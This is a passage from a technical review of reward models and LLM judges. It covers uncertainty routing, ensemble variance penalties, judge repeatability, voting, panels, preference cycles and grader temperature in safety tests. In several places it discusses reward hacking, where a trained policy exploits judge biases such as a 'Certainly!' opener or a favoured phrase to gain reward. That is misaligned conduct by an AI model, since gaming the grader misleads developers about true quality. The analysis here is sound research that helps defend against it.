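1. The model converts the prompt and the two answers into a list of 4,096 numbers. A layer with fixed random weights turns these into features $\phi$, and a weighted sum of the features gives the raw score $g$.
2. After training, the model goes through the training data once more with its weights frozen. This pass produces a matrix $\Sigma$, which is small in directions that the training pairs cover well and large in directions they hardly cover.
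3. For a new pair, the uncertainty is $u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$, with $\lambda = 10$. It is close to 1 for a familiar pair and larger for an unfamiliar one.
4. The model's final prediction is $g/u$, so an unfamiliar pair also gets a weaker preference.

Two answers of nearly equal quality give a raw score near zero, but this does not make $u$ large. This is deliberate, because a stronger judge can do little to separate nearly equal answers, but it may well score more accurately the kinds of answers that were absent from the small model's training data.

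The developer sets a threshold for $u$. The procedure uses the scalar model's prediction for pairs below the threshold and sends pairs above it to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing and then picks a winner or declares a tie. The procedure converts this verdict into a lead of +2, −2 or 0. An answer's advantage is its average lead over the other answers to the same prompt.

To check whether $u$ picks the right pairs to send, the team compared its selections with the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The next table gives the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer.

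| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 |

Sending the judge the most uncertain 24% of pairs achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that the judge could offer. These pairs also took the judge longer. The whole test took 107 seconds without the judge, 540 seconds with the judge on 24% of pairs, and 1,113 seconds with the judge on every pair, so about a quarter of the calls accounted for 43% of the added time. Routing by uncertainty still used time better than random routing, since sending 9.2% of pairs took 245 seconds and performed better than random routing that took 361 seconds.

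The method helped much less on safety data. The scalar model alone got 89.4% of RewardBench's safety pairs right, and DeepSeek-R1 got 91.1%, so there was little to gain. At the 42.5% setting, routing by uncertainty raised safety accuracy only to 90.0%, while random routing raised it to 91.6%. Perhaps the safety pairs resembled the training data, so their uncertainty rarely exceeded the threshold even when the scalar model was wrong about them. Most of the overall improvement came from reasoning problems and difficult chat questions.

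### Routing during training

Xu and colleagues then used the combined grader to train Llama-3.1-8B on 19,456 prompts. Each batch had 256 prompts with four answers each, giving six pairs per prompt and 1,536 comparisons per batch. The grader sent about 6% to 18% of these to DeepSeek-R1, depending on the threshold, or roughly 100 to 280 per batch. At the team's limit of 200 requests per minute, sending the largest share took less than a minute and a half per batch. Sending every pair would have taken nearly eight minutes per batch, or almost ten hours over the whole run.

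The trained policies were compared with fixed competitors on two benchmarks that use language models as judges. The figures are win percentages, and those for AlpacaEval are corrected for answer length.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard, uncertain | Arena-Hard, random | AlpacaEval, uncertain | AlpacaEval, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| About 6.5% | 28.9 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.7 |
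| About 9% | 28.9 | 27.7 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| About 18% | 29.8 | 28.5 | 26.5 | 26.0 |

Routing by uncertainty gave better policies than random routing in all six comparisons, but the differences are small. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points in each direction, so even the rise from 28.1% to 29.8% could be chance. Random routing at 6.5% produced a lower score than no routing. A stronger judge should not make the policy worse, so this drop is probably noise. It is almost as large as the best improvement in the table. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, the policies trained with and without routing scored about the same.

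The team did not train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 grading every pair, so the results do not show how well routing preserves the judge's benefit in training, as opposed to on a fixed set of pairs.

The method can also miss the scalar model's errors on familiar inputs, because $u$ measures only unfamiliarity. If the human comparisons in the training data consistently favoured long answers, the scalar model would learn this preference, long answers would look familiar, and few of them would reach the judge. Routing therefore won't catch a policy that exploits a mistake in the training data, though it can catch one that raises its score by producing unfamiliar outputs.

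### Ten reward models and one answer

Both of these methods require training a small model, and the order of the training data and the initial values of new weights are usually random. If a developer trains the same reward model twice, the two copies may give different grades.

In an early test, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024, *Towards Reliable Alignment*) used ten reward models with the same training data and settings to score a correct answer to the question of who created Superman. The scores differed widely. They then repeated the test on the preferred answers in four parts of RewardBench, covering ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4 in each part and ranged from about 3 to 14 overall. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of two points, and a two-point lead over another answer means an 88% preference.

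Some of this variation could arise because adding a constant to all of a model's scores does not change which answers it prefers. Banerjee and Gopalan therefore also looked at the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, where any constant cancels out. The gap also varied substantially between models. However, doubling every gap would not change which answers a model prefers, so the variance does not show how often two of the models would rank a pair differently. The models had similar accuracy on the benchmark.

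*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that had almost the same accuracy on data like their training data. On other data they diverged, especially when their underlying models came from pre-training runs with different random seeds. When two such models each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

The ten models of 2024 were less independent than this, although Banerjee and Gopalan describe them as independently trained. Banerjee and Gopalan first trained one complete model, based on Gemma-2B. They then froze everything except its last layer and added nine more copies of that layer, called heads. The final round of training changed only the ten heads, which have 2,048 weights each. This saved computation. The complete model took 51 hours to train on four GPUs, the ten heads took another seven, and the finished model produces all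 ten scores in one pass.

The shared base makes the spread harder to interpret. Ten separate models might disagree more, as the results with different pre-training seeds suggest. On the other hand, fitting a single layer on top of a frozen model has essentially one best solution, so ten heads should end up close together if they train for long enough. These heads trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may come from their random starting weights.

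### An objective that discounts uncertain rewards

If identically trained reward models disagree about an answer, a policy should perhaps rely less on that answer's reward. In a follow-up paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (July 2025), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan turn this idea into a training objective.

Their objective adapts the KL penalty, the penalty for moving away from the starting model that Liu and colleagues tried against reward hacking. With the ordinary penalty, a policy $\pi$ that gets an estimated reward $\hat R(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ tries to maximise the average of

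$$\hat R(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, which the next formula abbreviates as $L(x,y)$, is positive when training has made an answer more likely than it was at the start.

The variance-aware version scores each answer with all ten heads. It uses their mean as $\hat R$ and their variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ as a measure of uncertainty, and multiplies the penalty by this variance:

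$$\hat R(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\,L(x,y)$$

The penalty for raising an answer's probability is now larger when the heads give that answer different scores. If the variance is the same for every answer, the objective is the ordinary one with a different $\beta$.

Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start. Answer A has a mean reward of 4 and a variance of 4, and answer B has a mean reward of 3 and a variance of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the ordinary objective is highest when the policy gives A a probability of 73%. The variance-aware objective is highest when A gets only 33%, because the ten heads' scores vary more for A than for B.

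Banerjee and colleagues also give a formula for the best policy, in which an answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(\hat R/\beta\sigma^2)$. They compare it to the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh returns against risk. The formula is not correct when the variance differs between answers to the same prompt. The proof divides the whole objective by $\beta\sigma^2$, which changes where the maximum lies unless $\sigma^2$ is constant. The correct solution is

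$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y) - c(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right)$$

where $c(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. The difference matters because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. If every reward in the example were ten points lower, the correct solution would stay the same, but the published formula would give the uncertain answer A a probability of more than 99%. The experiments do not depend on this formula, since the training procedure maximises the objective itself.

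### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem concerns the risk that training makes the policy worse than the starting model. It assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus noise, which is independent across answers and normally distributed with mean zero and known variance.

The theorem compares two simplified training procedures, each of which may move the policy only a limited distance from the starting model. The ordinary procedure changes each answer's probability in proportion to its estimated reward. The variance-aware procedure changes it in proportion to the estimated reward divided by the variance. If $r$ is the list of true rewards and $\Sigma$ now stands for the table of noise variances, the probabilities of ending up no better than the starting model are

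$$P_{\text{ordinary}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r^\top r}{\sqrt{r^\top \Sigma\, r}}\right), \qquad P_{\text{aware}} = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that $P_{\text{aware}}$ is never larger than $P_{\text{ordinary}}$. The two are equal when all the variances are equal.

This guarantee covers risk, not average quality, so the variance-aware policy may improve less than the ordinary one, particularly when the estimated rewards happen to be accurate. The proof also omits the requirement that probabilities be positive and add up to 1, and uses a simpler measure of distance than the objective in the experiments.

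The assumption about noise is the larger limitation because it covers random error but not systematic error. If all ten heads overrate answers that open with "Certainly!", their variance on those answers will be low, and the objective won't discourage the policy from overusing that opener. Heads that share a frozen base are especially likely to share such mistakes because they use the same features. Separately trained models may share fewer of them, but *Helping or Herding?* concludes that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

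### What the experiments found

The 2024 paper tested the idea on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with continuations of at most ten tokens. A larger reward model, based on Llama-3-8B, supplied the "true" reward. The researchers trained 40 policies with each method. The starting model had an average reward of 0.19, the ordinary policies averaged 0.34 with a variance of 0.06, and the variance-aware policies averaged 0.22 with a variance of 0.012.

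The variance-aware policies were more alike, but they had also hardly improved. If the averages follow a normal distribution, these figures imply that about 39% of the variance-aware policies fell below the starting model, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The theorem predicts the opposite. A repeat with 100 policies per method matched the theorem's prediction. The averages were 0.41 and 0.43, and the same calculation puts about 2% of the variance-aware policies and 8% of the ordinary ones below the starting model.

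The follow-up trained 80 policies with each method in seven settings. One setting reused GPT-2 with the ten heads. In the other six, the policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B or Mistral-7B, and a prompted judge (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3) rated how aesthetically pleasing a text was. The judge returned a range, such as 30 to 50 out of 100, to represent disagreement among readers. Training used a random number from this range as the reward, and the midpoint was treated as the true reward.

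| Policy and grader | Variance, ordinary | Variance, aware | Worse than start, ordinary | Worse than start, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten heads | 0.076 | 0.012 | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral, Gemini 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral, Gemini 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen, Gemini 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen, Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 39% | 16% |
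| Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 29% | 24% |

The variance-aware policies varied less in every setting, by a factor of 2.5 to 9, with no statistically significant difference in average reward. On GPT-2, their average reward was now slightly higher, at 0.34 against 0.31, so the large gap from the first 2024 test did not recur.

Only four of the seven reductions in risk are clearly larger than chance would produce, although the paper reports all seven as significant. With 80 policies per group, a standard test of two proportions gives p-values of about 0.19 for the fall from 48% to 41% and 0.24 for each of the two falls from 29% to 24%.

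The six settings with prompted judges also fit the theory by construction. The researchers added noise with a known variance, centred on what they had defined as the true reward. Any consistent bias in a judge would have become part of that "true" reward, and the test could not have detected it. The policies also learned very little. The variances and risks in the table imply that the ordinary policies improved on their starting models by about 0.2 points or less on a 100-point scale. These changes are too small to show whether the method would protect a policy that trains long enough to find a reward model's weaknesses.

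The GPT-2 setting is the more realistic test because a separate model supplied the true reward. The risk fell from 29% to 5% in this setting. This is good evidence that disagreement between heads is informative, although the policy was very small and its answers very short by current standards.

### What publishing the weights fixes

A developer who trains a small reward model can freeze it and publish its weights. Anyone who downloads them can then rerun the original grading or grade new answers with the same model. A general-purpose judge does not guarantee this, because its provider can change or withdraw it. Roy Dipta and colleagues plan to release their eight small judges with the training examples.

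Saving a large judge's verdicts makes results less reproducible than using a smaller reward model. The same team ran its 32-billion-parameter judge at temperature zero with a fixed random seed and saved every response, so an identical question always received the same reward, even after an interruption. But if a repeated run differs from the original by even one word, the judge has to grade answers that were not saved.

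A scalar reward model is also less sensitive to the rounding differences that can change a judge's written verdict. It does not choose any words, so a change in the last digits of a calculation stays a change in the last digits of the score. (GRPO can still magnify such a change when all the scores in a group are nearly equal.)

If a developer published the training data and recipe but not the weights, someone who followed the recipe would get a reward model with about the same accuracy but different scores. The same problem arises when the original developer retrains the reward model because a safety rule has changed or a policy has learned to exploit it. The retrained model may score answers differently even when they are unrelated to the reason for retraining.

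These differences carry over to the policy. In *Helping or Herding?*, each policy became closely tuned to its own reward model, and the reward models' scores for the policies' answers diverged further as training went on. A high score from one reward model therefore does not reliably predict a high score from a retrained copy, and a policy trained with the copy may turn out differently.

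## Asking the same judge the same question again

A developer who keeps the large judge can ask it each question more than once. Repeating a question shows how much the judge's verdicts vary by chance. Taking the majority verdict reduces the effect of that variation but requires several calls per question.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how often three open-weight judges contradict themselves. The judges were Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 32 billion, and a version of Qwen that had learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Each judge graded the same material three times, with the same prompt and settings, on three tasks:

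- In SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its article.
- In SummEval, it gives a summary four marks from 1 to 5, for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.
- In MT-Bench, it reads two chatbots' answers to a question and a follow-up, then picks the better chatbot or declares a tie.

MT-Bench is the closest of the three to alignment data, and the judges were less consistent there than on the summaries. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs.

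| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Researchers commonly require an alpha of 0.8, and only Qwen 3 on SummaC came close. Model size does not explain the ranking, since Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen 3. Running the judges up to ten times gave similar results.

Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. In the other 38.7%, at most two of the three verdicts matched, so on average two runs disagreed on at least about 26% of all comparisons.

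On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their scores for coherence and factual consistency fairly reliably, but all three judges were erratic on fluency. A developer who has measured a judge's repeatability on one criterion therefore knows little about its repeatability on another.

### Choices, scores and wording

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare a pair of answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times. The models also scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The test was deliberately hard because both answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4.

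On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the judge's own majority for that task. The rate was 2.9% on 14 tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. For one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini gave its most frequent verdict in only 44% of the calls, a share that could fall below half because the judge could also declare a tie. At temperature zero, the average rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

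These rates do not reflect chance alone. The order of the two answers varied at random from call to call, so a judge's bias towards the first answer could also change its verdict. GPT-4o-mini favoured "answer A" on 21 of the 29 tasks, but the paper uses that label both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini had written. The figure could therefore reflect a position bias or a preference for the model's own writing.

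The scores separated the answers much less clearly than the choices did. The average gap between two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, while repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the variation is normally distributed, scoring each answer once would put a pair with a true gap of 0.36 in the wrong order 34% of the time, and GRPO would then favour the worse answer.

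Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can create a preference where none exists. That is plausible for the tasks on which the choices varied between trials. But noise doesn't explain a choice that a judge repeats in nearly every trial, even if the choice reflects something other than quality. On the tasks with consistent choices, the scoring scale may hide a real preference, because scores that cluster around 9 out of 10 leave little room to express a small difference.

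Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases (ten tasks, each with two judges). The second prompt also asked the judge to work step by step, and with 20 calls per prompt, an evenly split judge can produce a new majority by chance. Still, a developer who repeats only one prompt cannot detect such a change.

### What a majority vote buys

Suppose a judge prefers answer A with probability $p$ on each call, and the calls are independent. With an odd number of calls $n$ and no ties, the majority picks A with probability

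$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| $p$ on one call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 11 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

At $p = 0.7$, the second and third calls each add about 4 percentage points, while the sixth through eleventh add only 1.4 each. A judge with a fairly high $p$ needs at most three calls, and one with $p$ near 0.5 gains little even from eleven.

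Yagubyan's trials show the same pattern. A single call matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took three calls on average and reaching 95% took 11. For the easy tasks, three calls were enough for 95%. For the hard ones, 15 calls reached only 90%, and even 50 fell short of 95%. (The abstract gives 15 as the number for hard tasks at 95%, which the detailed results contradict.)

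In the Meta and Yale training run, grading each rollout once took 3,840 GPU-hours. Eleven votes per rollout would take about 42,000, nearly as much as the entire pairwise run would have used.

A developer can make fewer calls by stopping as soon as the result is certain. If the first two of three votes agree, the third cannot change the majority. Skipping it in those cases reduces the average from 3 calls to 2.42 at $p = 0.7$ and to 2.18 at $p = 0.9$.

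Scores from repeated calls can be averaged instead of put to a vote. Averaging divides the random error by the square root of the number of calls, so a standard deviation of 0.6 falls to 0.35 with three calls and 0.18 with eleven.

Voting also made the judges in *Rating Roulette* more accurate. The next table compares their verdicts on SummaC with human labels. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

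| Judge | One run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A judge with sampling turned off, as at temperature zero, is probably about as accurate as a single run with sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off harms accuracy, but the three drops, of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, are no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. The developer does lose the 1.4 to 3 points that a vote across runs would have added, because every run gives the same verdict.

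### Spending calls where the scores vary

Since some answers need many calls and others need one, giving every answer the same number is wasteful. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, propose a rule for dividing a fixed number of calls. If answer $i$ has score variance $\sigma_i^2$ and has received $n_i$ calls so far, the next call goes to the answer with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, whose average score is the least certain. Over a budget of $B$ calls, each answer receives a share proportional to its variance:

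$$n_i \approx B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

If a judge's scores have a variance of 0.1 for one answer and 0.9 for another, splitting 20 calls evenly between them gives standard errors of 0.10 and 0.30. The rule assigns two calls to the first answer and 18 to the second, which makes both standard errors 0.22.

The rule reduces the largest error, as intended, but leaves the average squared error unchanged at 0.05. The average is the same under both divisions for any set of variances. To minimise it, a developer should instead divide the calls in proportion to the standard deviation, which here means five and 15 calls and an average of 0.04. Developers using GRPO have some reason to care about the largest error, because one bad score distorts the advantages of its whole group.

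In practice nobody knows the variances in advance, so the full method, ROBIN-HOOD, starts with a fixed number of calls for every answer and estimates the variances from them. It then applies the rule with a cautious upper estimate.

The test of ROBIN-HOOD used 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Two small judges, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, scored each answer 30 times on each of four criteria, and the simulated calls drew on these stored scores. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.413 with the calls divided evenly and 0.265 with ROBIN-HOOD. Even division with 100,000 calls left a largest error of 0.291.

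Saha and colleagues say their adaptive method saves about half the calls. Their results support this for four of the eight combinations of judge and criterion. In the other four, 50,000 adaptive calls were less accurate than 100,000 evenly spread calls. For Llama's helpfulness scores, for example, the error was 0.314 with the adaptive calls and 0.265 with the evenly spread ones. They also tuned the length of the opening phase on the same experiments, and when the length was poorly chosen, the advantage at 50,000 calls disappeared.

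The opening phase used about 20 calls per answer. That may be practical for a stored dataset that many training runs share, but probably not for rollouts that the policy uses once and discards.

### Panels of different judges

Asking a judge the same question again cannot correct its usual mistakes, so developers also combine different judges. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes.

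Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli then computed how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated. For $k$ judges with an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of effective votes is

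$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The number of effective votes falls as the judges' errors become more correlated, from one per judge at a correlation of 0 to one in total at a correlation of 1. The average correlation here was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

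The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates predicted about 94% accuracy on the first dataset. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But sorting the items by human disagreement explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and the simulation. The effective number was also 2.0 on RewardBench's answer pairs.

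In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when its votes are equivalent to only a few independent ones.

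A developer with some labelled examples can find out which judges are worth calling. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, add a judge only if it makes the panel's predictions noticeably more accurate on held-out labelled examples. Some judges pass this test only for a certain kind of prompt, and the procedure calls them only for that kind.

On JailbreakBench, a safety test, the best single judge had a squared error of 0.118. A statistical model that combined all seven judges reduced it to 0.107. The selective procedure reached 0.109 with an average of 2.3 calls, about three-quarters of the improvement with a third of the calls. On two other datasets, the procedure stopped after one judge. On RewardBench, the full panel was clearly better, with an error of 0.020 against 0.029, so no fixed panel size suits every task.

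There is little evidence on whether panels of judges improve a reward. Gupta and Joshi found one study in which a method that accounts for correlated errors helped and another in which such methods closed little of the gap. Neither study tested the methods in reinforcement learning.

### Verdicts that contradict each other

Pairwise verdicts can conflict even if the judge answers each question only once. It may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no set of rewards can represent such a cycle, because $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$ is impossible. Any method that converts the verdicts into rewards for training must therefore contradict at least one of them.

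Random errors alone can produce cycles. If A is better than B and B is better than C, and the judge gets each pair right independently with probability $p$, the three verdicts form a cycle with probability $p(1-p)$. This probability is 9% for a judge that is right 90% of the time, and only 25% for one that picks at random.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted cycles and two other kinds of contradiction. In one, a judge ties A with B and B with C, but picks A over C or C over A. In the other, its scores contradict its choices, as when it scores A higher but picks B. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scores and choices disagreed on 23.3% of pairs, and 15.2% of sets of five answers contained a cycle or a contradiction about ties.

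Most of the conflicts among choices involved ties. The usual way of handling position bias creates ties, because a developer asks for each comparison in both orders and records a tie if the two verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds the probabilities that the judge assigns to each outcome across the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and a tie 0.1 when A comes first, and A 0.4, B 0.5 and a tie 0.1 when B comes first. The usual method records a tie, but the sums are 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for a tie, so TrustJudge picks A.

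For scores, the judge marks out of 100 instead of 5, and the method uses the expected score, as the Meta and Yale team did. Both changes require access to the judge's probabilities but no further training of the judge.

The share of conflicting scores and choices fell from 23.3% to 14.9%, and the share of contradictory sets of five fell by 71%, from 15.2% to 4.4%. Accuracy improved much less. The judge's choices matched the human-checked answers in 81.6% of cases, up from 80.4%, so it made only 6% fewer mistakes. Accuracy rose more for smaller judges, such as a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which went from 72.1% to 78.9%.

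An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on 58.8% of pairs, giving scores that conflicted with its choices. The ordinary Llama model of that size did so on 29.7%. The team suspects that training on mathematics had damaged the reasoning model's ability to judge. Unlike the successful reasoning judges at Meta and Yale, it had not been specially trained to grade.

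The team also used the new scores to choose pairs for DPO. On AlpacaEval, the win rate of a Llama 3.1 8B policy rose from 20.9% with marks out of 5 to 24.2% with the new scores. After a correction for answer length, the gain shrank from 3.2 points to 1.4, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 3.7 to 1.7. More than half of each gain may therefore come from longer answers.

### Removing cycles before each update

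Another method corrects the judge's verdicts without changing the judge. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe one such procedure, Topological Consensus Rewards, which they originally called Deconflicted Graph Rewards. They found that when current judges compared answers in groups of four, 5% to 9% of groups contained at least one cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with the 62.5% expected from a judge that chose at random for every pair.

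Before each update of the policy, the procedure takes these steps:

1. The judge compares every pair of rollouts in the group. Each win becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie produces no arrow.
2. A simple algorithm arranges the answers in a line. It moves unbeaten answers to the front and winless ones to the back, and when there are neither, it next takes the answer with the best balance of wins over losses.
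3. It deletes every arrow that points from a later answer to an earlier one. The remaining arrows cannot form a cycle.
4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, and GRPO converts these rewards into advantages as usual.

The paper illustrates this with five answers whose true order is A to E. The judge gets nine of the ten pairs right but prefers E to B.

| Answer | Wins minus losses | After deleting "E beats B" |
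|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +4 |
| B | 0 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | −2 |
| E | −2 | −3 |

Deleting the one wrong verdict restores the true order, but the algorithm does not reliably find that order. Once A is at the front, B and C have equally good records, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which comes next. If C comes next, the algorithm also deletes the correct verdict that B beats C, and C can end up with a higher reward than B. For groups this small, a program could check every possible order and find the one that contradicts the fewest verdicts.

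To measure the effect on training, the team trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 prompts from real chats, with Qwen3-32B as the judge and five runs per method. The starting model scored 49.1 on Arena-Hard. Training raised the score to 51.6 when the reward was simply the share of comparisons won, to 52.9 with the cycles removed, and to 52.5 with HodgeRank, an older ranking method that fits numbers to all the verdicts at once.

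The gain of 1.3 points is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 1 point for each method. With five runs per method, a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.09. The advantage over the plain share of wins was clearer on MT-Bench, where the first answer in a conversation scored 8.06 out of 10, against 7.58. Deleting cycles can affect only the groups that contain one, so a much larger effect would have been surprising.

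*ELSPR* (2025) applies the same idea to the judge's own training data, using cycles to identify comparisons to clean up.

A judge with fewer cycles is not necessarily more accurate. Of four prompts tried with Qwen3-32B, the most accurate (85.7%) produced the most cycles (6.7% of groups), and the least accurate (76.8%) produced the fewest (2.3%). The cautious prompts led the judge to declare more ties, which do not form cycles.

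### Repeating the same mistake

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared the scores with ratings from nine people.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with human ratings | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

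Llama was the more consistent judge but the less accurate one. GRPO would cancel the error if the judge overrated every answer by the same amount, but it cannot correct a low correlation with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.275, so the judge's scores account for less than 8% of the variation in those ratings. The human raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them does not explain the low correlation. The test was extreme because the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model. Stronger judges should do better on more typical answers.

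Voting makes such errors more frequent. In the bottom row of the voting table, a judge that picks the better answer on 30% of calls picks it in only 8% of majority votes of 11 calls.

During training, voting can also make a weakness in the judge easier to exploit. Suppose an opening phrase wins the judge's approval for a bad answer on 70% of calls. With a majority vote over 11 calls, the phrase works 92% of the time, so the policy gets a more reliable reward for using it. If the phrase had worked on only 30% of calls, the same vote would have cut its success rate to about 8%.

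None of the measures of consistency can distinguish a judge that is consistently right from one that is consistently wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer answer repeats its verdict on every call, produces no cycles in its preferences, and gives the same result with one vote as with many. A developer can discover the error only by comparing the verdicts with something other than the judge, such as human labels or a fixed rule.

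## A safety test whose grader changed its verdicts at temperature zero

Developers also use judges to test whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and a failed test can delay a release. In September 2025, Japan's AI Safety Institute released aisev, free software for such tests. According to Japan AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026), the software implements a guide with ten criteria, including control of toxic output, privacy and robustness to adversarial prompts. A language model grades the answers, and each item receives a pass or a fail.

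Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1.0. When Tamba repeated identical runs 20 times, items near the pass mark flipped between pass and fail, with disagreement of up to about 50% on a single item. The verdicts on that item must have split almost evenly, so a single run would have been about as likely to pass it as to fail it.

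Other safety researchers have also left a grader's temperature unset. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of whether models refuse harmful requests consistently, ran one judge at temperature zero and left another, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the default of 1.0. The tested models' responses also varied between runs. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got a refusal on some runs but not on others, so fixing the grader's settings removes only part of the randomness in a safety test.

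### What temperature and seed control

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every candidate. The temperature $T$ determines how these numbers become probabilities. If "pass" and "fail" are the only plausible candidates and the logit of "pass" is higher by $d$, then

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

| Lead of "pass" ($d$) | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T$ close to 0 |
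|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 51% | 100% |

At temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, even a lead of 0.02 decides the verdict every time, provided the logits stay the same.

A seed instead fixes the random numbers that the software uses to choose among tokens, so the same seed and the same logits give the same text even at a temperature of 1.

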